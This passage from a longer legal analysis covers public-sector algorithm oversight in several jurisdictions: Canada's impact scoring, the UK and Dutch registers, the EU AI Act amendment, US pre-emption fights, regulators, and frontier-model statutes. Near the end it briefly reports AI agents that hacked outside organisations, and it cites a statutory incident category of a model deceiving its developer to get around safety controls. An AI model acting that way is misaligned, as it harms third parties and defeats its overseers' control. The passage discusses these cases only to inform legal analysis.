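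Suppose a Canadian department ran a heating grant like Mrs Hale's and wanted to use the same fraud score. The maximum scores below are real, but the department's scores are invented.

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Department's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Why the department wants to automate, and whether it needs new legal authority | 22 | 12 |
| System | What the system can do and who built it | 17 | 9 |
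| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it changes in use | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they can be reversed | 52 | 26 |
| Data | Personal information, bias and accuracy | 55 | 28 |
| Total | | 169 | 90 |

The department's 90 points are 53% of the maximum. Scores from 51% to 75% put a system in Level III, "high impact", the second highest of four levels.

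The department then answers the questions about precautions, such as whether it consulted the people affected, tested its data for bias and kept an audit trail. These are worth up to 77 points. If the department scores at least 62 (80%), it can deduct 15% from its risk score. This lowers the risk score from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II, "moderate impact".

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the safeguards for each level in an appendix. At Level II, the software may decide without a person's direct involvement. At Level III, a person must make the final decision, and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At least one outside expert must review Level II and III systems, according to the Government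 of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

In this example, a single point can decide whether a claimant is entitled to a human decision. With 61 points for precautions the system stays at Level III, and with 62 it falls to Level II. Any scale with cut-offs has this problem. A worse problem is that, under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If it didn't know about risks worth six points, its total would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the system would again drop to Level II. For questions about risk, the instructions should require the option with the highest score, so that a department has a reason to find out the answer.

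The form still makes officials do useful work early. They must complete it when they begin designing the system and again before launch, publish the final version and review it regularly. At the concept stage, they must also consult the department's lawyers about whether it has the legal authority to proceed, an authority that Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked.

But the department scores its own system, and ministers set the rules and can change them without a vote in Parliament. The Canadian scheme therefore provides scrutiny and publicity, but not the democratic approval that the argument calls for. For the UK, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose compulsory assessments, completed either during design or before a public body buys a system. The timing matters because officials who have already paid for software have a reason to conclude that it is safe.

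### What the registers leave out

An *algorithm register* is a public list of the automated systems that public bodies use. It can help legislators only if it is reasonably complete, and neither the British nor the Dutch register is.

The UK government made its register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, compulsory for central departments in 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, up from six a year earlier. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), compiled by campaigners with no power to demand answers, had already listed 55 tools by October 2023, though some of them may fall outside the official scheme.

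Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later put the official total at 136 records from 73 public bodies. The government had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every tool within the scheme that departments had identified as of March that year, and the article on the OECD's website reports that it did. The promise left out the agencies and other public bodies attached to departments, and it depended on each department's own list. In *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Ian Murray said that nobody is required to keep a central tally of every tool in use, so it is impossible to say what share of those tools the register contains.

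No statute requires British departments to publish these records. Murray explained in the answer that the government enforces the policy through spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), the official guidance, describes a less strict check. It applies to spending requests with certain risk ratings, and a team that does not commit must explain why but is not automatically refused. The guidance is a year older than the minister's answer, so practice may have become stricter. Even a stricter check would miss a caseworker who starts using a chatbot that her department has already paid for.

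The Dutch register is much bigger, with 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025 (Algorithm Register, *Dashboard*, 2026). Amsterdam had published 69 and Utrecht 45. Maastricht had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined.

These totals should be compared with the number of systems in use. In December 2024, two years after the register opened, Open State Foundation's *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* (2024) estimated that public bodies had registered only 2% of the algorithms that significantly affect people. That figure depends on a guess at how many such algorithms exist. The national audit office, the Court of Audit, had firmer evidence in October 2024, when it asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, of which 5% were in the register.

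Members of the Dutch parliament passed several motions about slow progress in registering algorithms, and in 2025 the ministries promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of the year, according to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Other letters reported that customs had published all 48 of the significant algorithms it had identified, while the tax administration had dealt with 39 of its 84, grouping some together to make 35 entries (Tweede Kamer papers, 2025). The agency that handles business subsidies had registered 13 of the 38 algorithms it had found (Tweede Kamer papers, 2025). Parliament got these figures by repeatedly asking for them, which is probably its most useful contribution to the register.

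A register entry may also reveal very little. In October 2026 Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported that government auditors had examined 37 entries from ten national organisations. Officials had nearly always filled in the administrative details correctly, but two-thirds of the entries left the field for impact assessments empty, and the field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only pros. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries. Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought from a supplier, and two called this a blind spot.

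The same auditors looked at how eight organisations used the government's guidance on managing algorithms. Six were barely aware of it. Only three could largely show that the algorithm under review complied with the GDPR.

One system missing from the register belongs to the agency that pays childcare benefits. Since 2022 the agency has used an algorithm to identify parents who may have to repay a lot of money, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found by the algorithm. But in May 2025 the Court of Audit found serious defects and warned that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had still not registered it.

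### Auditors and committees

The Court of Audit could criticise that algorithm because it has access to the agency's systems and does not need a parent to complain first. In 2022 it examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met its basic requirements. An audit office usually cannot order an agency to stop, so the effect of its findings depends on whether legislators follow them up.

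Britain's Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, made recommendations on AI in March 2025. It noted that the official register had held just 33 records that January. By May 2026 the technology department had postponed most of the remaining deadlines, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). For example, it moved work on how the government buys AI from January to September. The department blamed reorganisation and staff shortages but promised to carry out every recommendation. The committee can summon officials to explain a missed deadline but cannot impose a penalty.

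Committees of inquiry have stronger powers to find out what happened, but they usually start after the damage is done. The Dutch parliament's inquiry into childcare benefits questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission, which was set up by the government rather than Parliament, had similar powers.

### The EU rewrites its own law

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and places duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that public bodies use for benefits, policing and asylum. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changing the Act before that date.

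The European Parliament backed its own version of the amendment in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiations with the member states' governments failed in April but succeeded in May (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In the final vote on 16 June, support fell to 423, with 57 against and 174 abstaining (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it replaced (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

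High-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that assesses benefit claims, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations previously had to make sure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they need only take steps to support that understanding (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026).

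Supporters of the delay argued that organisations could not yet comply. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and relies on technical standards to turn such phrases into tests that a supplier can run. The standards were late, and some countries' supervisory authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* states that the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. Lon Fuller's list supports this argument because it includes the requirements that a law be intelligible and possible to obey.

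Fuller also thought that laws should be reasonably stable, and companies that prepared for the published deadline of August 2026 are now worse off than competitors who waited. People assessed by these systems will go without the new protections for another sixteen months. The effect may last longer, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Everyone involved in writing the standards, including participating companies, also learns from the postponement that lateness can bring more time.

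The case for delay is good only for duties that depend on technical standards. The amendment also postponed one that does not, the requirement that public bodies assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them. Canadian departments have used a questionnaire to make similar assessments for years.

The same amendment shows that legislators can move quickly. Early in 2026 there was an outcry after users got Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people. The EU responded by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers companies that sell a system for that purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent it, and organisations that use one to make such material. Legislators left engineers to choose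 the safety measures.

### Washington and the states

In the United States, the argument is about whether Congress or the states should make the rules for AI. Congress can override state laws on many subjects, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

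In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous, and told officials to draft a bill. In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so state AI laws remain binding unless Congress overrides them or a court sets them aside. The task force can argue that a state is unlawfully regulating business beyond its borders, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork produced mostly in other states.

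Supporters of pre-emption say that companies, especially small ones, cannot follow fifty sets of rules for one product, and that a large state such as California can in effect legislate for people who did not elect its lawmakers. Opponents reply that states have acted where Congress has not, and that their laws let everyone see what works. The 2025 proposal was open to this objection because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. A federal statute that set real duties would be easier to defend.

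The order would leave states free to regulate their own governments' purchase and use of AI. If Congress followed it, the Arkansas legislature could still decide how the state's software sets hours of home care, whatever happened to laws about private companies.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty binds only signatories that go on to ratify it, and it comes into force about three months after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

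Countries that join the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Governments must assess risks and impacts before and during use, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Countries report to one another under the convention, but it does not create an international court where Mrs Hale could bring a case against an agency.

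The convention lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. A country may apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures", so two countries that ratify it could place very different obligations on the companies that build AI.

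## Independent regulators and who checks them

The authority that hears complaints under the Council of Europe's convention will often be a *regulator*, a public body that checks whether organisations obey particular laws and can usually penalise those that don't. A regulator is *independent* if neither the government nor the organisations it supervises can tell it what to decide. In practice, this depends on who can appoint and dismiss its leaders, who controls its budget, and whether anyone may give it instructions.

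The GDPR requires each EU country to give its data protection authority its own staff and a separate budget. The authority's members may not take instructions from anyone, and a government can dismiss them early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Hungary broke an older version of this rule at the start of 2012, when it abolished its data protection commissioner's office and so cut short András Jóri's six-year term. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 2014, but Jóri did not get his post back.

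A legislature can also undo a regulator's decision without removing the regulator. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU bodies use personal data. In 2022 it ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to sort or delete large amounts of data that Europol had kept without establishing whether each record concerned a suspect, a witness or some other kind of person. A few months later EU legislators changed the law to let Europol continue using the data it already had, under certain conditions. The supervisor sued, arguing that the change undermined its independence. On 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because the supervisor had not shown that the change directly affected its own legal position.

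*EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish digital rights blog, goes too far in arguing that the ruling makes the supervisor meaningless. The supervisor kept its powers. The Court did not decide whether the change was lawful, so people whose data Europol holds may still be able to challenge it, but they probably know much less about Europol's files than the supervisor does.

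In the United States, regulators have recently lost much of their independence. By statute, the president can remove a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. He had already ordered independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House and to follow his interpretation of the law. In April he told agencies to give low priority to indirect discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, then began closing complaints based on it. A job applicant who thinks that hiring software disadvantages people like her can still sue, but without the help of the agency's investigators.

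### What an inspector can find

A regulator can often choose what to examine, whereas a court has to wait for someone to sue. Suppose nobody has complained about the program that wrongly refused 6,000 of 200,000 pensioners because it averaged their income over four weeks. An inspector who picks 200 claims at random and compares them with the Act should find about six of these refusals, and the chance of finding none is about 0.2% (0.97²⁰⁰). If the law gives her the power, she could then order the agency to correct the rule for everyone.

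Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made nearly 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part. The audits were voluntary, so a company with worse practices might have declined.

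Regulators can also require a company to change a whole system. The FTC accused Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, especially in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Under a settlement in December 2023, the company could not use the technology for security purposes for five years, and it had to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Because the company settled, no court tested the allegations.

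Oversight bodies depend on the agencies they investigate for accurate information. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme's income averaging was lawful. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.

### A complaint under the AI Act

Suppose Mrs Hale lives in an EU country where all the AI Act's duties apply, and the benefits agency stops her grant because her fraud score is 74. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits or to withdraw them, so the system that scored her is probably high-risk. The program with the four-week average probably falls outside the Act, because a recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt and Spain's BOSCO would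 probably have fallen outside it for the same reason.

Article 27 requires the agency to assess how the score could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The agency must describe how it will use the system, whom the system might harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It sends the results to the national *market surveillance authority*, which enforces most of the Act in that country but does not have to approve the assessment. The duty also covers private companies that provide public services, and lenders and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about individuals. An amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets an organisation reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. This saves work, but an assessment focused on privacy may leave out other harms, such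 as a pensioner going without heating.

Once the agency uses the score, Article 26 requires it to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, watch for problems and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The agency must also tell Mrs Hale that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about her.

Mrs Hale can then ask the agency for an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles her to learn the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have a limited effect, partly because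 the GDPR already has a similar one. But the GDPR right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, whereas Article 86 covers any decision that is based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affects the person. If a caseworker genuinely considered the score before stopping the money, Mrs Hale would probably need Article 86.

If the answer is poor, she can complain to the national authority under Article 85. The authority can demand the technical documents and training data, and can see the source code if documents and tests are not enough to show whether the system complies. It can order the supplier or the agency to correct the system or stop using it. Each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act does not require it to give her a ruling. Her position would be stronger under the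 GDPR, which lets people sue a data protection authority that ignores a complaint for three months. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that judges must also fully review an authority's decision to reject a complaint.

Supervision is divided if the agency uses a language model to assess claims and one company built both the model and the system around it. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, then supervises the company, while the national authority still supervises the agency. A national authority that suspects the company of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to intervene, and the Office has four months to decide. The AI Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose fines. National authorities still supervise most systems used in policing, border control and courts.

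None of these regulators can award Mrs Hale her grant. She would still need an appeal or judicial review in her own country, though a regulator's findings could give her evidence.

Only part of this route was open in December 2026:

| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agency's duties (Article 26) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
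| Explanation (Article 86) | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but probably unusable until 2 December 2027 |
| Complaint to the national authority (Article 85) | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| National authority's general powers (Article 74) | In force since 2 August 2026, though some countries were late in setting up their authorities |
| AI Office's powers over systems (Articles 75 to 75d) | In force |
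| National appeals and judicial review | Available as before |

The amendment did not postpone Article 86. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium, gives August 2026 as the article's starting date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the Act's list already identifies them. Mrs Hale could complain to the authority now, but she would probably have to show that the score was one of the practices the Act bans, such as social scoring.

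### Three kinds of regulator

Data protection authorities have the widest reach, because almost every automated decision about a person uses personal data, whether the software follows fixed rules or learns. They also have more complaints than they can easily handle. Lower Saxony's authority received 4,022 in 2025, about 70% more than the year before, according to DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026). With the same staff, it would have about 40% less time for each complaint. One reason for the increase is that chatbots now offer ready-made complaints. This helps people who cannot afford a lawyer, but some of the letters are long and cite invented case numbers.

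Specialist AI authorities should understand models better, but they have had little time to show it. Spain created the EU's first national AI agency in 2023. The AI Office has more power over large companies but less formal independence, because it is part of the Commission, which also proposes EU legislation and promotes European AI. The amendment requires "adequate resources" for the Office without giving a figure.

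The United States has no general AI regulator. Agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission apply older laws in their own fields, and state attorneys general, most of whom are elected, enforce consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it considered the average default rate at each applicant's college. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on the model.

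| | Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) | EU AI Office (2025) | US EEOC (fiscal year 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 | More than 125 | About 2,200 |
| Budget | About €28 million | Part of the Commission's budget | $455 million |
| New cases | 11,091 | No comparable figure | 88,531 |
| Money | €652 million in fines imposed | None, as its power to fine began in August 2026 | Nearly $700 million obtained for workers |

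Few of the EEOC's cases involve software, so its figures are a poor measure of its work on AI. By 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed more than €3 billion in fines since the GDPR took effect but had collected only about €20 million, mainly because companies need not pay while they appeal.

A data protection authority would probably be the most useful of these for Mrs Hale's fraud score, because it already has powers over the agency and must respond to her complaint. Someone who knows benefits law would be more help to her with the four-week average.

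### Checking the regulator

Power is concentrated in a regulator that investigates a company, interprets the law, finds a breach and sets the fine. The amended AI Act therefore protects companies that the AI Office investigates. The Office must tell a company its preliminary findings, give it access to much of the file and publish its final decision. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office does not profit from a large penalty. If an inspection needs a national judge's permission, the judge can check beforehand whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary.

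Companies can challenge binding decisions of the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, directly in the EU courts, National Law Review reports. Complainants have fewer rights under the AI Act. If the AI Office declines to investigate, it must give its reasons to the national authority that asked it to, but the amendment to the Act does not require it to give them to the person who complained.

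#### Loper Bright

American courts used to give federal agencies considerable freedom to interpret the statutes they enforce. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 ruling, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read the statute differently.

The US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). Fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay up to about $710 a day for government observers on their boats. The statute let the agency require observers but did not specify who would pay in the companies' part of the industry. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to decide for themselves what the law means. They can find an agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to accept it just because the statute is unclear.

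The ruling did not decide who had to pay for the observers. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and judges still defer to agencies on many questions of fact and policy. Earlier cases decided under *Chevron* still stand as precedent. State courts reviewing state agencies follow their own rules.

At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan cited AI as a subject on which Congress cannot foresee what its statutes will need to cover. In her dissent, she argued that Congress would usually want experts to fill such gaps. The majority replied that interpreting statutes is the judges' own expertise. Both points have force, because whether a hiring model is "reliable", for example, is partly a technical question, while which companies a statute covers is mostly a legal one.

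In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received robocalls in which a fake voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in a primary election. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under a 1991 statute, so callers generally need consent to use them. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in a case about faxes that trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretation of that statute. A company sued over AI calls can now argue that the FCC was wrong. It may well lose, since a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense, but the outcome is uncertain until the courts decide.

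*Loper Bright* can also help people who want more regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If the FCC adopted one, a state could argue that Congress never gave the agency that power, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency. If Congress wants an agency to decide which AI systems need safeguards, it should say so in the statute and set limits on the agency's choice.

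#### The Bavarian file

Regulators may also have to follow the rules they enforce. Joachim Lindenberg, a journalist, complained to Bavaria's data protection authority about a company in May 2022. That October the authority told him it had found breaches and would issue a formal warning if they continued. When he asked for a copy of the data it held about him in the complaint file, the authority refused, citing a Bavarian law that gave people no right to see a supervisory authority's files (Rijo, 2026, *Bavaria's data watchdog faces November 5 EU ruling on access requests*).

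On 5 November 2026 the Court of Justice ruled in Lindenberg's favour. It held that an authority handling a complaint has the same basic duty as a company to let the complainant see his data, because it collects, stores and uses that data for purposes that EU law largely sets. It also held that a state law cannot remove this right completely. The authority had argued that it needed to protect other people and its own independence. The judges answered that it could black out other people's details, and they did not see how answering such requests would threaten its independence.

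According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft auch von der Aufsicht*, the ruling covers a person's own data, not the whole file. Lindenberg could use it to find out what the authority had recorded about him, but not necessarily why it had only threatened the company with a warning. The authority had already let him see the file in 2024 without accepting that it had to, and he continued the case to establish the principle.

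### Capture, slowness and overreach

*Capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the organisations it supervises. Critics often accuse Ireland's Data Protection Commission of capture, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In December 2020 the commission proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and in 2021 it raised the fine to €225 million after the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) intervened. In 2025 the Irish government appointed a former Facebook lobbyist as one of the commissioners. But the commission fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024, and no other authority objected to its draft decision. Low fines may also reflect caution about appeals, and regulators need some staff who know the industry. The WhatsApp case is stronger evidence of capture than the appointment, because other regulators who saw the same file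 thought the proposed fine was too low. The AI Office has no comparable board that can overrule it.

Regulators are often slow. The Dutch fine against Uber came six years after the drivers' complaint. Berlin's data protection authority has only recently issued warnings over political parties' targeted advertising in the 2021 German election, according to Härting in *Follow the Rechtsstaat Folge 201*. But regulators can act quickly through temporary orders. In March 2023, ten days after a data leak at ChatGPT, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. For someone whose benefits have stopped, a temporary order within days could help more than a large fine years later.

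The Italian order also shows why companies complain of *overreach*, which is when a regulator exceeds its powers or uses them too harshly. The order cut off a whole country before OpenAI could put its case. Appeals can correct overreach, but a successful appeal doesn't always prove that it happened. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, about £7.5 million. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it thought the ICO had no jurisdiction over a company that served foreign police forces. In October 2025 a higher tribunal decided that the ICO did have jurisdiction and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal.

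## Applying public law standards to AI companies

The dispute over Clearview's fine was about territory. Nobody doubted that data protection law binds companies, but most public law binds only the state. If a benefits agency refuses Mrs Hale's grant, she can ask a court whether the agency had legal authority and followed a fair procedure. If the agency's language model starts misreading letters about arrears after the company behind it retrains it, she usually has no such claim against the company. Yet a few companies build the strongest models and decide what those models refuse to do and whom they serve.

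In the United States, the constitutional right to due process applies to a private organisation only if it counts as a *state actor*. Catherine Jackson's electricity company cut off her supply without a hearing, saying she hadn't paid. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to a hearing, even though the state licensed and regulated the company, which may have had a monopoly.

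English judges pay more attention to what an organisation does. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal allowed judicial review of the Takeover Panel, a private body that regulated company takeovers without statutory power. But in *YL* (2007), the House of Lords held that a private care home was not performing a public function under the Human Rights Act when it housed an elderly woman under a council contract. Parliament reversed the result for such care homes the next year.

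### The case for wider duties

People who want to extend public duties to AI companies point first to their power over essential interests. Suppose Mrs Hale's benefits agency, bank and landlord all use the same model, and it counts her £400 of arrears as monthly income. She could then lose a grant, a loan and a flat because of one company's mistake. The usual objection is that legislatures have regulated supermarkets and electricity companies, which also control things people need, through specific rules on matters such as food safety and disconnection, without treating them as branches of the state. This is a good reason not to copy constitutional law wholesale, but it assumes that someone will write specific rules for AI companies.

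Another premise, that people cannot leave, is mostly untrue of chatbot users. They can switch to a competitor in minutes, which gives developers a reason to treat them well. But the premise holds for Mrs Hale, because the agency chose the model and she cannot take her claim to another agency. Competition may even hurt her if the agency prefers the cheapest supplier.

The premise about public work under contract is the strongest. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal warns that companies can escape constitutional duties when governments hand them decisions. In West Virginia, a supplier's secret algorithm cut the Medicaid funds of a woman with severe developmental disabilities from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. A federal court agreed that the lack of clear standards violated due process. But she had sued the state official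 in charge, so the court didn't need to treat the supplier as part of the state. In the humanities grants ruling, Judge McMahon similarly held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications. Suing the government works better when the agency can change the system than when only the supplier can.

Katyal also wants outside review of AI systems whose training data leave minorities out, by analogy with the American theory that judges should protect minorities whom the political process ignores. The analogy has a weakness, because being included in a data set does not give people a vote. Black families were probably over-represented in the data behind the child welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and that increased the risk of bias against them.

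Companies have rights of their own. xAI has invoked free expression in a lawsuit against Colorado's attorney general, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls AI systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a social media platform's choice of posts can be protected expression, but it sent the cases back without deciding whether the state laws at issue were valid. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's words as speech.

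Applying public law standards to AI companies also risks giving the state control over speech. If judges treated a developer as a state actor, the First Amendment would limit the developer's freedom to stop its model from producing racist abuse. If a government agency enforced neutrality instead, officials would decide which answers were neutral. A US executive order of July 2025 already requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and the administration that wrote the order also applies it.

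These objections are much weaker against procedural duties. In 2021 Germany's Bundesgerichtshof held that Facebook could set its own rules on posts, but had to tell users when it removed a post, and give them reasons and a chance to respond before it blocked an account. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to give reasons for such decisions and to handle complaints. An AI company could follow similar rules when it suspends a customer and still decide what its model says. However, these duties would protect customers, so they wouldn't help Mrs Hale, who isn't one.

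### Contracts, liability and frontier statutes

A public body can get some of what Mrs Hale needs through its contract with the supplier, which could require the supplier to keep records, announce changes to the model, allow independent tests and give evidence to a court. With such terms, Houston's school district might have been able to check its teachers' scores. But a small council has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, and Mrs Hale generally cannot enforce a contract she is not a party to unless it gives her that right.

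Consumer law deals with what companies tell their customers, and product liability law with injuries from defective products. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general brought several such claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, they include deceptive trade practices, negligence and *strict liability*, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless, and the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation. In the EU, a new product liability directive expressly covers software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The directive can ease the burden of proof when a product is too complex for the injured person to prove the defect. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate Mrs Hale for losing a £300 grant.

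California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is aimed at much larger harms. It covers *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and defines them by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need

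6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

just below the threshold. Later training counts too, so an update could bring the model within the statute.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute also protects certain employees who report dangers. Katyal had argued for whistleblower protection in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, because insiders can see what companies keep from everyone else as trade secrets. The revenue threshold partly answers the objection that regulation crushes small competitors.

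SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A company doesn't need permission to release a model, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The law defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a model that hacks a website without hurting anyone would count only if it fit another category, such as deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

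New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and will give them 72 hours to report incidents of critical harm, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

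### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. All but Arizona's are Republicans (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

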